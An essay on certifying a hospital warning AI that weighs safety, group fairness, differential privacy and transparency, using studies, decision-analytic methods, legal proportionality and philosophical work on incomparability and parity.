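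### Who bears the cost of privacy protection

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to calculate, at each training step, how each record would change the model, reduce any large change to a set limit (clipping), and add random noise. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about e^ε, where a lower ε means stronger protection.

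Records from small or unusual groups tend to require larger changes to the model, so clipping removes more of what the model could learn from them. Researchers first showed in 2019 that this can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Later work suggested that developers could avoid the problem by choosing settings specifically for private training instead of reusing those that suited ordinary training.

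Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets with ε = 5. They compared two groups in each, such as men and women, and tried up to 384 combinations of settings. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six. The table gives two measures of its effect on the gap between groups. Ranking quality is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

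| Dataset and task | Accuracy gap under private training | Ranking gap under private training | Effect of tuning on the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Wider | Not clearly wider | Narrower |
| LSAC (bar exam results) | Not clearly wider | Not clearly wider | Narrower |
| Compas (re-arrest) | Wider | Wider | Added gap removed |
| ACSEmployment (employment) | Not clearly wider | Wider | No improvement |
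| CelebA (photographs of faces) | Wider | Wider | No improvement |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Wider | Wider | No improvement |

The accuracy gap widened on four datasets, and tuning removed the added gap on only one of them. On the employment data, an assessor would have found harm to fairness by measuring ranking but not by measuring accuracy. The conflict between privacy and fairness is therefore real on several datasets, but an assessor can't assume that a new system will have it. Tuning can also weaken privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data.

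Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, divided people by both group and outcome. They attacked models as the hospital's privacy test does, by guessing whether a record was in the training data. Differential privacy brought the attacker's guesses close to chance for most subgroups, but the models lost accuracy very unevenly. In one test on a bank's marketing data, accuracy for customers with the favourable outcome fell by about 40 points in the younger age group and 35 in the older one, while accuracy for the other customers rose slightly.

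This should concern a hospital more than an average loss would, because emergencies are the less common outcome on a ward, as the favourable outcome was in the bank's data. A private model can keep a respectable overall accuracy by predicting the common outcome nearly every time, but a warning system that did so would be useless.

Suleymanov and colleagues also found that differential privacy often improved fairness scores, because accuracy fell for every group and the gap between them shrank. A warning system that misses half of all emergencies in both groups has a gap of zero, so an assessor needs each group's miss rate as well as the gap. Overall accuracy can't replace these group-level measurements. When Suleymanov and colleagues applied fairness corrections without differential privacy, overall accuracy changed by only 1 to 3%, but accuracy for single subgroups changed by as much as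 33%.

### Leaks from fairness corrections and explanations

There is a plausible reason why Version D combines a small gap with a high attacker's gain. A correction makes the model learn more from a small group, where each record has more influence. Suleymanov and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the trace a record leaves is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a record in a group one-tenth the size leaves a trace about ten times as strong.

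*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a test record in a set of coloured digit images, first in a minority subgroup and then in a majority one, and measured how much the trained model leaked about it. The measured leakage, ε, was at least 1.145 for the minority record and 0.043 for the majority one. This means some result was roughly three times as likely with the minority record as without it, while the majority record made almost no difference. The paper's own defence, which removed risky records before training, removed more from minorities, and the model then performed worse for those groups.

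Fairness corrections don't always increase leaks. An early study by Chang and Shokri found that they did, but mainly for decision trees. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 models to classify photographs of faces and found that existing attacks worked less well after correction. The corrections had made the models less confident about most of their training data, which left attackers less information to exploit. Suleymanov and colleagues also found that the effect varied. One method reduced the risk most for a complex type of model and performed poorly on simpler ones.

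Tian and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, which compares the original model's answers with the corrected model's. The differences reveal more than either model alone. If D is a corrected version of A, and the developer sells A to one hospital and D to another, an attacker with access to both could use this method, and the 9 points in the table might be too low. An assessor should test D with A available to the attacker, and the developer may be able to reduce the risk by withdrawing A.

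The evidence for leaks through explanations is older. Datta and colleagues cite research showing that listing the features behind each prediction helps an attacker work out who was in the training data. Other studies they cite used explanations to build close copies of a model. The conflict arises because an explanation gives extra information about how the model treats a case. Its size depends on who receives the explanation. Clinicians who already have a patient's record learn little new about that patient, while a public website that explained every alert would be much riskier. The privacy test should therefore give the attacker the same explanations that real users get.

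### Language models

Developers of language models can also use differential privacy, but there is less evidence about its effect on fairness. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma-1B with two ordinary models from the same developer, Google, on four kinds of test. They describe VaultGemma-1B as the only publicly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start (ε = 2).

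One kind of fairness test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar sentence without the stereotype. A score of 50 means no preference. On one set of sentence pairs, the private model scored 58 and the others scored 63 and 64. On a test about gender and occupations, the private model scored 50 and the others scored 59 and 62. In these tests, privacy and fairness improved together.

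The improvement did not carry over reliably to the text the models wrote. In one test of whether they wrote more positively about men or women, the average gap was 2.2 points for the private model and 0.4 for each of the others. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, the private model scored close to 50, where 50 indicates no bias, but this is not evidence of fairness. The model answered only about a third of the questions with a clear answer correctly, no better than guessing among three options, and a model that guesses at random shows no preference for stereotypes. With only one private model to study, it is also hard to separate the effect of privacy from other differences in training.

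### Designs that reduce the conflict

Several researchers have reduced these conflicts by changing the design. Some methods adjust the clipping limit during training, but it can fall so low that the model learns little from minority groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit, which improved accuracy for the worst-served class. None of the alternatives compared did better on both overall accuracy and the treatment of the worst-served group.

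*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites studies in which careful tuning and adjusting only a small part of the model kept privately fine-tuned language models competitive. Dai and Xiao cite an older result from medical imaging, where private training lowered performance by 2% at the hospital that supplied the data but raised it by 5% at outside hospitals. The likely reason is that the model memorised less about the first hospital's patients. A certifier who tested only at the first hospital would have recorded a conflict between privacy and accuracy that did not exist at the others.

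Other remedies work only in some cases. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately made the quality of artificial records more equal across groups, but under strong privacy protection the minority was again at a disadvantage. Demelius and colleagues tested a modified form of private training designed to protect accuracy across groups, which seldom did harm but did not reliably help. A developer who claims that a conflict is unavoidable should therefore show which alternatives they tried on their own data, since results on other data prove little.

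### From measurements to a shorter list

An assessor's first step is to measure every version on the same patients, using criteria chosen beforehand, reporting results separately for each group, and testing against an attacker who has realistic access.

The second is to state how uncertain each figure is. If the developer tested version A on 1,000 patients and it missed 4 emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 10 per 1,000, using a 95% interval. If C missed 7, its range would be about 3 to 14, so the test would not establish that A is safer. If the developer tested 10,000 patients and A missed 40 emergencies and C missed 70, the ranges would be 2.9 to 5.4 and 5.5 to 8.8 per 1,000, and the difference would be clear.

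Privacy figures have a different kind of uncertainty. The result of an attack is only a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack may achieve more, as Tian and colleagues demonstrated. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound that no attack can exceed, but it may be very loose. At ε = 5, it allows one record to make a result almost 150 times as likely. The true risk lies between the two bounds, so an assessor should ask for both where a proof exists.

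The third step is to look for better designs. For version B, the assessor could ask whether the developer tuned the settings for private training and tried other clipping methods. Suppose that work produced a version that matched B on every criterion except that it missed 5 emergencies instead of 7. The new version would dominate B, and 2 of B's 3 extra misses compared with A would have been due to poor design, not privacy. The hospital example assumes that the developer has searched and found no such version.

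The last step is to remove every dominated version, meaning any version that another available version matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier. C dominates E, so E drops out. A, B, C and D each do better than every other version on one criterion, so all four stay.

Only C dominates E. A and D are worse than E on privacy and transparency, and B is worse on fairness and transparency. If the developer withdrew C, E would have to return to the list. E could also return if the assessor added a criterion on which E beat C, such as the false-alarm gap. This is a practical difficulty for Dai and Xiao's proposal to keep every measure. With twenty fairness measures in the table, nearly every version would be best on at least one, so almost none could be removed. Their tolerance ranges help by letting an assessor ignore differences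 too small to matter, but each additional measure still needs a justification.

With the four criteria in the table, A, B, C and D remain. Moving from any one of them to another improves at least one criterion and worsens at least one other.

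## Setting minimum levels that gains elsewhere cannot offset

A certification panel may easily decide how many missed emergencies it would refuse to accept, even if it cannot say how much privacy one missed emergency is worth. It can then set a minimum level, which is a result on one criterion below which a system fails regardless of its other results. When lower figures are better, as with missed emergencies, the level is a maximum. The lack of a common scale does no harm at this step because the assessor compares misses only with misses, and one attacker's gain only with another.

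Suppose the panel for the hospital's software sets the levels at the head of this table:

| Version | Missed emergencies per 1,000 (at most 8) | Gap between groups (at most 6 points) | Attacker's gain (at most 8 points) | Alerts explained (at least 40%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45% | Passes |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 45% | Fails on fairness |
| C | 7 | 4 | 3 | 85% | Passes |
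| D | 5 | 2 | 9 | 50% | Fails on privacy |
| E | 8 | 5 | 4 | 80% | Passes |

B fails although it protects privacy better than any other version, and D fails although it has the narrowest gap between patient groups. Minimum levels rule out what decision analysts call compensation, in which a good result on one criterion makes up for a bad one on another.

Version E passes, though only just on safety. C dominates E, so a certifier who only checked E against the minimum levels would approve a system worse than one the developer already has. The panel therefore still has to remove dominated versions. It can do this before or after applying the levels and will be left with A and C either way, because any version that dominates a passing one is at least as good on every criterion and so also passes.

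### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order would rank A against C, which minimum levels do not do. The panel ranks the requirements, compares the versions on the top one, and looks at the next only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Like minimum levels, this method needs no common scale.

The choice of top requirement matters too much. Of the five versions, A wins if safety comes first, D if fairness does, B if privacy does and C if transparency does. No two versions tie for best on any requirement, so the other three never affect the result. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, propose minimum requirements for six principles, including the four here, but add that "no rigid hierarchical structure exists between them". That seems right for a hospital. Putting safety first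 would favour a version missing 4 emergencies per 1,000 over one missing 4.1, even if the safer version leaked every patient's record.

The panel could try to repair this by ignoring small differences, but its rankings could then become circular. Suppose it puts safety first, treats differences of up to 2 missed emergencies as ties, and breaks ties by transparency. D then beats A, since they are 1 miss apart and clinicians understand more of D's alerts. C beats D for the same reason, since they are 2 misses apart and clinicians understand more of C's alerts. But A beats C, because they are 3 misses apart, which is too many to count as a tie. Whichever of the three the panel picks, another ranks above it. Minimum levels can't cause this problem, since the panel judges each version separately.

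### Where the levels come from

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, the provider sets the minimum levels, and its management is responsible for the policy on how to set them. The draft also has an annex on objective evidence for the criteria. This evidence matters because the provider gains from lenient levels.

A limit can be based on present practice. If the paper charts now used on the wards fail to flag 8 emergencies per 1,000 patients, a limit of 8 means that no version may do worse than the charts. This does not work for privacy, because a paper chart has no training data to leak. Matching it would require an attacker's gain of zero, and all five versions would fail. The privacy limit needs some other basis, such as what an attacker could do to a patient with the information.

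### A small shortfall against a large gain

Version D exceeds the privacy limit by 1 point. Even if the developer improved D until it missed no emergencies, it would still fail, while E, with 8 misses per 1,000, would pass. If the panel then approved E, it would give up 80 timely alerts per 10,000 patients because D was 1 point over the privacy limit.

Defenders of fixed limits can reasonably reply that developers need to know what to build, and that a panel which waives one limit for an impressive result elsewhere will soon face requests to waive the rest. But predictability alone is hardly worth 80 emergencies. A better defence is to set a minimum only where the panel would refuse the result whatever it got in return. If the members want to approve the improved D, 8 points was a target and they should have called it that. Few levels will pass this test, and those will be fairly lenient,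 so the panel will have more versions left to compare in other ways.

### When no version passes

If the panel had allowed at most 5 missed emergencies and required clinicians to understand at least 60% of alerts, A and D would have failed on transparency, C and E on safety, and B on both.

The panel isn't obliged to approve any version, so it can refuse all five. But that would leave the wards with their paper charts, which miss more emergencies than four of the five versions do. A strict safety limit could therefore make patients less safe. Before accepting that outcome, the panel can ask the developer for another design, or certify a version for a narrower use in which it does meet the levels. If the panel decides to relax a level, it should give a reason that would hold for any developer's product and apply the new level to versions it has already refused, so that it doesn't keep adjusting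 the levels to fit the latest product.

### Results close to the limit

E misses 8 emergencies per 1,000 patients, which is exactly the limit. If the developer tested E on 10,000 patients and it missed 80 emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be from 6.3 to 10 per 1,000 (95% interval). The panel has to decide in advance how to treat this uncertainty.

The panel could require the top of the range to be 8 or lower, as evidence that the true rate is within the limit. In a test of that size, A passes easily, but C fails because its range runs up to 8.8. If C kept missing 7 per 1,000, the developer would have to test it on about 31,000 patients for it to pass. Alternatively, the panel could fail only versions whose whole range is above the limit. A version that missed 90 emergencies among 10,000 patients, or 9 per 1,000, would then pass too.

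Fairness is much harder to establish. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients deteriorate, half in each group. The measured gap for version A is then uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the panel can't reliably tell A's gap of 5 points from B's gap of 8. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point would take about 340,000 patients. A panel that demanded firm proof on every criterion would probably certify nothing, so the panel may have to pool results from several hospitals, or accept weaker evidence on fairness and say so.

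The panel should also count every test. A version that misses an average of 10 emergencies per 1,000 patients has a one-in-three chance of missing 8 or fewer in a test on 1,000 patients. A developer who can run the test three times and submit the best result has a 70% chance of passing with that version.

### Whether the levels hide the trade-off

A panel member who knows the figures can choose levels that produce the result they want. Lowering the safety limit from 8 misses to 6 removes C and E and leaves only A. Raising the transparency level from 40% to 60% removes A and leaves C as the only undominated version. A member who favoured A could therefore secure it without arguing that 3 emergencies matter more than 40 points of understanding.

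Setting the levels before anyone sees the results prevents this kind of tailoring but does not remove the trade-off. The panel presumably sets the privacy limit at 8 points rather than 2 because it suspects that a limit of 2 would cause too many emergencies to be missed, and that is a judgment about privacy and safety together. So the objection is largely correct. But with fixed levels, the panel makes this judgment once, in public, for every developer, instead of again for each product with the developer in the room. It can also publish how far each level would have to move to change a result. D would pass if the privacy limit rose by 1 point, and B would pass if the fairness limit rose by 2.

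### Rights as a source of minimum levels

Fundamental rights might provide minimum levels that depend less on the panel's preferences. Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a right to be limited only if the limitation is set out in law, respects the "essence" of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It applies to the hospital's developer only indirectly, through the AI Act's duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

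The essence of a right works like a minimum level, because no benefit justifies interfering with it. In the 2015 *Schrems* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, the court had struck down a law that made companies store records of who contacted whom. It found the law disproportionate, but held that the essence was intact because the records did not reveal what people had said. The essence is evidently narrow, and an attacker's gain of 9 points would hardly reach it, so the panel can't derive its limit of 8 from the Charter.

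Outside the core, courts apply the proportionality test. They ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would do as well, and whether its benefit justifies the interference. Collecting extra data for version D was suitable, since the gap between groups is 3 points narrower than in A. It was necessary if no other design would have narrowed the gap as much and leaked less, a condition close to no other feasible version dominating D. Courts can judge suitability and necessity without a common scale. Judging whether the narrower gap justifies 3 more points of attacker's gain seems to require one, and legal theorists disagree about whether judges can answer such questions rationally.

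The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argues that they can. For Alexy, a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle, such as a constitutional right, demands fulfilment as far as circumstances allow. The more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy grades both sides as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4) and, in the simplest version, divides them:

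Weight = interference with one principle / importance of satisfying the other

The interference is justified if the result is below 1 and unjustified if it is above 1. If the panel grades D's extra privacy risk as light and its gain in fairness as moderate, the result is 0.5, so the extra risk is justified. If it grades both as moderate, the result is 1, a stalemate in which Alexy leaves the legislator free to choose. A fuller version also includes each principle's abstract weight and the reliability of the evidence.

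Veel, in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, cites the best-known jibe at balancing, the American judge Antonin Scalia's remark that it is like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Francisco Urbina's 2017 book against proportionality, which Stacey reviews in *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, also argues at length that without a common measure, a judge can't work out which decision achieves more overall. Stavros Tsakyrakis objects that balancing presents moral judgments as if they were measurements. Another worry is what remains of a right if it holds only after passing a balancing test. *Human Dignity and Proportionality* notes that the liberal tradition imagines rights as "trumps" over policy considerations.

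Virgílio Afonso da Silva, who defends Alexy, replies that judges compare a particular interference with privacy and a particular gain in safety, not privacy and safety in the abstract. He adds that judges have to give reasons for calling either one light or serious, as they do for the premises of any legal argument. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, likewise treats balancing as moral reasoning rather than measurement. Endicott (2014), in *Proportionality and Incommensurability*, accepts that judges must often decide between incommensurable interests and that this has drawbacks, but sees no better way to protect rights.

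Da Silva seems right about lopsided cases. We don't need a unit of value to see that a trivial privacy risk should not block a large gain in safety. Alexy's numbers are harder to defend, because giving a serious invasion of privacy and a serious loss of safety the same 4 assumes the common scale that the critics deny exists. In close cases such as A and C, three grades will also tend to produce a stalemate, which doesn't help the panel decide.

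Balancing can, however, produce a minimum level. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once weighed the proper functioning of criminal justice against the life and health of a defendant who was too ill to stand trial. It held that continuing a trial breaches the defendant's rights if there is a proximate danger of death or serious injury. Later judges could apply that condition without balancing the two principles again. A certification panel could likewise set its privacy limit by weighing privacy against safety for ward monitoring in general, and then hold every product to that limit.

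### People who refuse any trade-off

Some panel members may reject this exercise and say that no leak of patient data is ever acceptable. Baron and Spranca (1997) studied such refusals in *Protected Values*. A protected value is one that people will not trade for anything else, least of all money. Baron and Spranca theorize that it expresses an absolute rule about actions rather than a concern with their consequences. People with a protected value for forests, for example, tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

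Taken literally, a protected value for privacy sets a minimum level of zero leakage. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether people mean such values literally. In one, they asked participants to think of a benefit great enough to justify an act they had called unacceptable however great the benefit. Among participants asked to do this for half of the items, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed the same on the others.

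Another experiment concerned genetically engineered wheat that might kill people with allergies or wipe out wild species. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if there was no chance of a given harm. In those cases, they still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the risk was 1 in 10 million, but only 7.5% of the time when the risk was 1 in 10. They may have rounded the tiny risk down to zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in their last experiment. Acceptance again fell as the harm grew.

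Baron and Leshner also asked people to choose between cuts to two government programmes. When both programmes served protected values, participants saw nothing immoral in sacrificing either one in 66% of cases. In 23% they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for ordinary values. The samples were small and mostly students answering hypothetical questions, and many protected values survived every challenge. Still, their description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" fits the results well.

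Refusing to trade also has a social side, which Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, examined. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value, such as life, against money, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other. They told 228 people about a hospital director. In the tragic version, the director had one liver and two dying boys. In the taboo version, the director could save one boy, Johnny, or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7:

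| Trade-off | Average outrage after a quick, easy decision | Average outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tragic (one child or another) | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| Taboo (a child or money) | 3.23 | 4.48 |

Thinking for a long time made the director look wiser in the tragic case but worse in the taboo case, where even a director who saved Johnny drew more outrage after hesitating (about 3.4) than after deciding at once (1.5). What counts as taboo depends on who is judging. In another of their experiments, buying and selling things like votes, organs and adoption rights outraged students from most political groups but hardly bothered libertarians.

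A panel that weighs privacy against missed emergencies is making a tragic trade-off, and has little to fear from showing how long it deliberated. A developer who weighs either one against engineering costs is making a taboo trade-off and has a reason to hide it. This may be why some consultants told medical device makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate file. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, says people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a tragic one. A developer whose savings on training led to a privacy leak could therefore claim that the leak was necessary to catch emergencies. The panel would need the developer's record of alternative designs to tell which trade-off the developer had made.

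Protected values might also affect where the panel sets the levels. Three experiments in Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* found that people who hold such values are especially averse to harmful acts as opposed to harmful omissions. A missed alert looks like an omission, while a leak results from how the developer handled patients' records, so a panel with protected values might set a stricter limit for privacy than for safety without noticing why. The evidence is mixed, though, because *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* links protected values to duties to act rather than to prohibitions, which would lead the panel to prioritise preventing missed emergencies.

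If a member insists on zero leakage, the panel can ask them Baron and Leshner's questions, such as whether a gain of a tenth of a point over chance would be too much if the software caught every emergency. If the member would accept that gain, they have begun to say where the limit should be. If not, they are proposing a level that all five versions fail, and the panel can debate that proposal.

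## Telling a hard comparison from a tie or a lack of evidence

Versions A and C both pass the minimum levels, and neither dominates the other. A misses 4 emergencies per 1,000 patients and C misses 7, but C does better on fairness, privacy and transparency.

Suppose the panel has studied these figures and still can't say which version is better. The members may lack evidence, the two versions may be equally good, or "better" may be too vague to apply. The comparison may also be hard for some other reason. The panel needs to know which explanation is right, because a ward trial would help if evidence is missing but waste money if the versions are tied.

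### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have all used a short argument that rules out a tie, and Chang states it in general form. To apply it here, suppose the developer improves A to make A+, which misses 3.9 emergencies per 1,000 patients and is otherwise identical to A.

1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
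4. Therefore A and C are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because equal things are interchangeable in comparisons. If two people are the same height, anyone taller than one is taller than the other. Likewise, if A and C were equally good, A+ would be better than C because it is better than A. This contradicts premise 3, so A is neither better than C, nor worse, nor equal to it.

Premise 2 is secure because A+ dominates A. Premise 3 is a judgment, but a plausible one, because A already catches 30 more emergencies than C per 10,000 patients. If that doesn't put A ahead of C, an advantage of 31 is unlikely to put A+ ahead. A panel member who thinks the extra emergency does put A+ ahead should conclude that A and C were tied or nearly tied.

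In practice, nobody could detect such a small improvement, because telling 3.9 misses from 4 in separate tests would take about three million patients per version. This doesn't defeat the argument, which concerns true rates, but the panel may not be able to judge such a small difference either. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, advises enlarging any improvement that falls within the judge's margin of error. The panel could instead consider a version with 3.5 misses. If that version is not better than C either, the case against a tie is stronger.

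Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves:

| Account | Relation between A and C | Response to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are exactly equal, but nobody knows which | Premise 1 or premise 3 is false |
| Incomparability | No positive relation holds | All the premises are true |
| Parity | A fourth relation holds, so they are comparable | All the premises are true |
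| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better | Premises 1 and 3 are neither true nor false |
| Imprecise equality | They are roughly but not exactly equal | The premises rule out only exact equality |
| Permissible preferences | A reasonable person may prefer either | All the premises are true |
| Universal comparability | One is better or they are equal, though it may be vague which | The premises are not all true in the same sense |

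### What the panel is comparing

The premises must all use "better" in the same respect, called the covering consideration. Suppose a panel member compares A with C as tools for nurses, but A+ with C as uses of the hospital's budget. The member could accept every premise without learning whether A and C are tied, because the two comparisons use "better" in different respects.

The panel's covering consideration is acceptability for a stated purpose. Chang doesn't require a covering consideration to name a single quality to which safety, fairness, privacy and transparency all contribute. "Goodness as a career", for example, can be a bare list of things that matter in a career, such as salary, interesting work and time for family, and it can still be true that one career is better than another in that respect. Acceptability as a warning system can likewise be a list of the four requirements.

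The panel does have to complete the list by stating which wards and patients it means, whether the alternative is the present paper charts, and whether anything else counts, such as the purchase price. Two members who differ over whether price counts haven't yet disagreed about A and C. Chang thinks people can settle some questions of this kind, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity, by agreeing on a definition. A definition can't settle how heavily each agreed consideration counts, because that is a question about value.

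"Acceptable for this purpose" is therefore definite enough once the panel has agreed on the purpose and the list, but it still won't rank A and C. The members could produce a ranking by adding an exchange rate between missed emergencies and the attacker's gain to the definition, though they would then have to defend the rate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson holds that an overall comparison is neither true nor false if it serves no practical function, as with ranking all works of art by their aesthetic value. Her view hardly applies to A and C. A hospital will run one warning system on a ward, so somebody has a practical reason to compare them.

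### A ranking that nobody knows

The most cautious explanation is that A and C have a ranking and the panel hasn't found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Regan argues that of any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. Very different things are hard to compare, so people who find neither better may have misjudged.

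In the hospital example, the comparison may be hard because evidence is missing. Until the developer runs a ward trial, nobody knows whether staff act more reliably on C's alerts. If they do, C could also be the safer version.

Chang replies with a case where ignorance is implausible. A person tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. The question is only which drink tastes better to this person, so there seems to be nothing left to find out.

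A certifier has no such authority over what is acceptable. For cases like this, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent shown in their writing. The members study the work in detail, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and has not simply failed to find a winner. Anyone who believes in a hidden ranking and calls the conclusion an error must, Chang says, explain why careful people make the same error so often.

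The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since hard comparisons are the ones careful people would get wrong. *Hard Choices* also argues that people need more confidence before acting when the stakes are higher. Someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights may keep walking to work, but they would need to be much surer that they hadn't left a baby in a parked car. With lives at stake, a certification panel should be slow to conclude that further inquiry is pointless.

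On this account, the assessor should gather more evidence, which works for the ward trial. But if the panel knew every fact about how A and C perform, the only thing it might still not know is how much safety matters compared with privacy and transparency. No trial can measure that, so the members could only keep deliberating.

### Incomparable or on a par

Raz describes a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable.

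Raz also argues that some things must be incomparable. People are indignant when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, believing that companionship and money can't be compared is part of being capable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chang's objection that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also gives little reason to think A and C are incomparable. Patients routinely give up some privacy to get better treatment, and nobody thinks this shows a failure to understand either.

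Chang's main objection to incomparability is that the small-improvement argument excludes only three relations. If there is a fourth, A and C may still be comparable. Chang uses the chaining argument to show that they are, and it would run as follows for the hospital's software.

C dominates a version of A that misses 7 emergencies per 1,000 patients but is otherwise identical to A, so that version and C are comparable. Reducing its misses by 0.1 at a time turns it into A after 30 steps. Chang's principle is that when two things are very different in kind but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. If this principle holds at every step, A is comparable with C. The small-improvement argument has already shown that A is not better than, worse than or equal to C, so a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

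*Hard Choices* describes parity by two features of the difference between options, its direction and its size:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | More than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |

Two options are on a par if they have very different qualities but are roughly similar in overall value, as two very different essays may be when both deserve a B. A and C seem to fit this description.

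Parity is not transitive, since A can be on a par with C, and C with A+, even though A+ is better than A. This affects which versions the panel can remove as dominated. Suppose the panel judges fairness by several measures and finds two versions on a par in fairness. If one of them is ahead on privacy and they are equal in everything else, the panel still can't conclude that this version is better overall. It is not worse in any respect, but Chang points out that "not worse" is weaker than "at least as good". The panel also can't represent parity by giving each version a range of values and treating overlapping ranges as a draw. *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves mathematically that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

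Chang accepts that the chaining argument fails when people compare things by a rule instead of balancing one consideration against another. If the panel compared versions only by dominance, C would be better than the version with 7 misses but incomparable with the version with 6.9, so one small step would be enough to make the versions incomparable. The argument therefore assumes that the panel can balance safety against the other requirements, even if only roughly.

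A more damaging objection is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The usual explanation is that "heap" is vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument depends on "comparable" being vague in the same way, and doubts that any argument of this type can establish parity. Chang had suggested that comparability is all or nothing, and so perhaps not vague, but conceded that this might not be decisive. Boot rejects the principle about small changes and sides with Raz. Someone who believes that A and C are incomparable has little reason to accept the principle, because on that view some small change in the series must end comparability.

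Raz and Chang would agree that more measurement won't produce a winner. According to Raz, neither choice goes against reason, so the assessor may accept either. Chang argues that a person facing options on a par can gain a new reason to choose one by committing to some feature of it, such as C's clear alerts. Her examples are mostly personal, such as careers and marriages, and it is less obvious that an assessor may create reasons this way on behalf of patients.

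### Vague comparisons

John Broome uses a series like the one in the chaining argument to reach a different conclusion. C stays fixed while A's misses fall from 7 per 1,000 to zero. C is better when A's misses are at 7, and we can suppose everyone agrees that A is better at zero. Neither A nor C is clearly better in some zone between those points. If the zone contains only one version of A, Broome counts that version as equal to C. If it contains several, it may be false of each that it is better than C and false that it is worse, as Raz and Chang think. Alternatively, both claims may be neither true nor false, like the claim that someone with very thin hair is bald.

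Broome argues for the borderline reading with his collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that C is better than A, and not false that A is better than C, then A is better. Suppose the middle of the zone is as Raz and Chang describe, but its edges are vague. At the edge near zero misses, it is false that C is better, and neither true nor false that A is better. The principle then implies that A is better there, so the edge is not vague. Since "better" is plainly vague, Broome concludes that the whole zone consists of borderline cases.

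Broome's collapsing principle has attracted many counterexamples. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, describe a sculptor who is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier, so it must already include some of the crown. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue can't include all of the crown. Together, these conclusions imply that only part of the crown belongs to the statue, which nothing in the story supports.

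Vagueness can explain hard comparisons without Broome's principle. Words like "better" and "acceptable" are already vague, so the explanation needs no new relation between options. Chang objects that people may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison. Someone who had to sort a balding man into a pile marked "bald" or "not bald" could toss a coin, and two people who sorted him differently would not really disagree. But a coin toss would not settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo.

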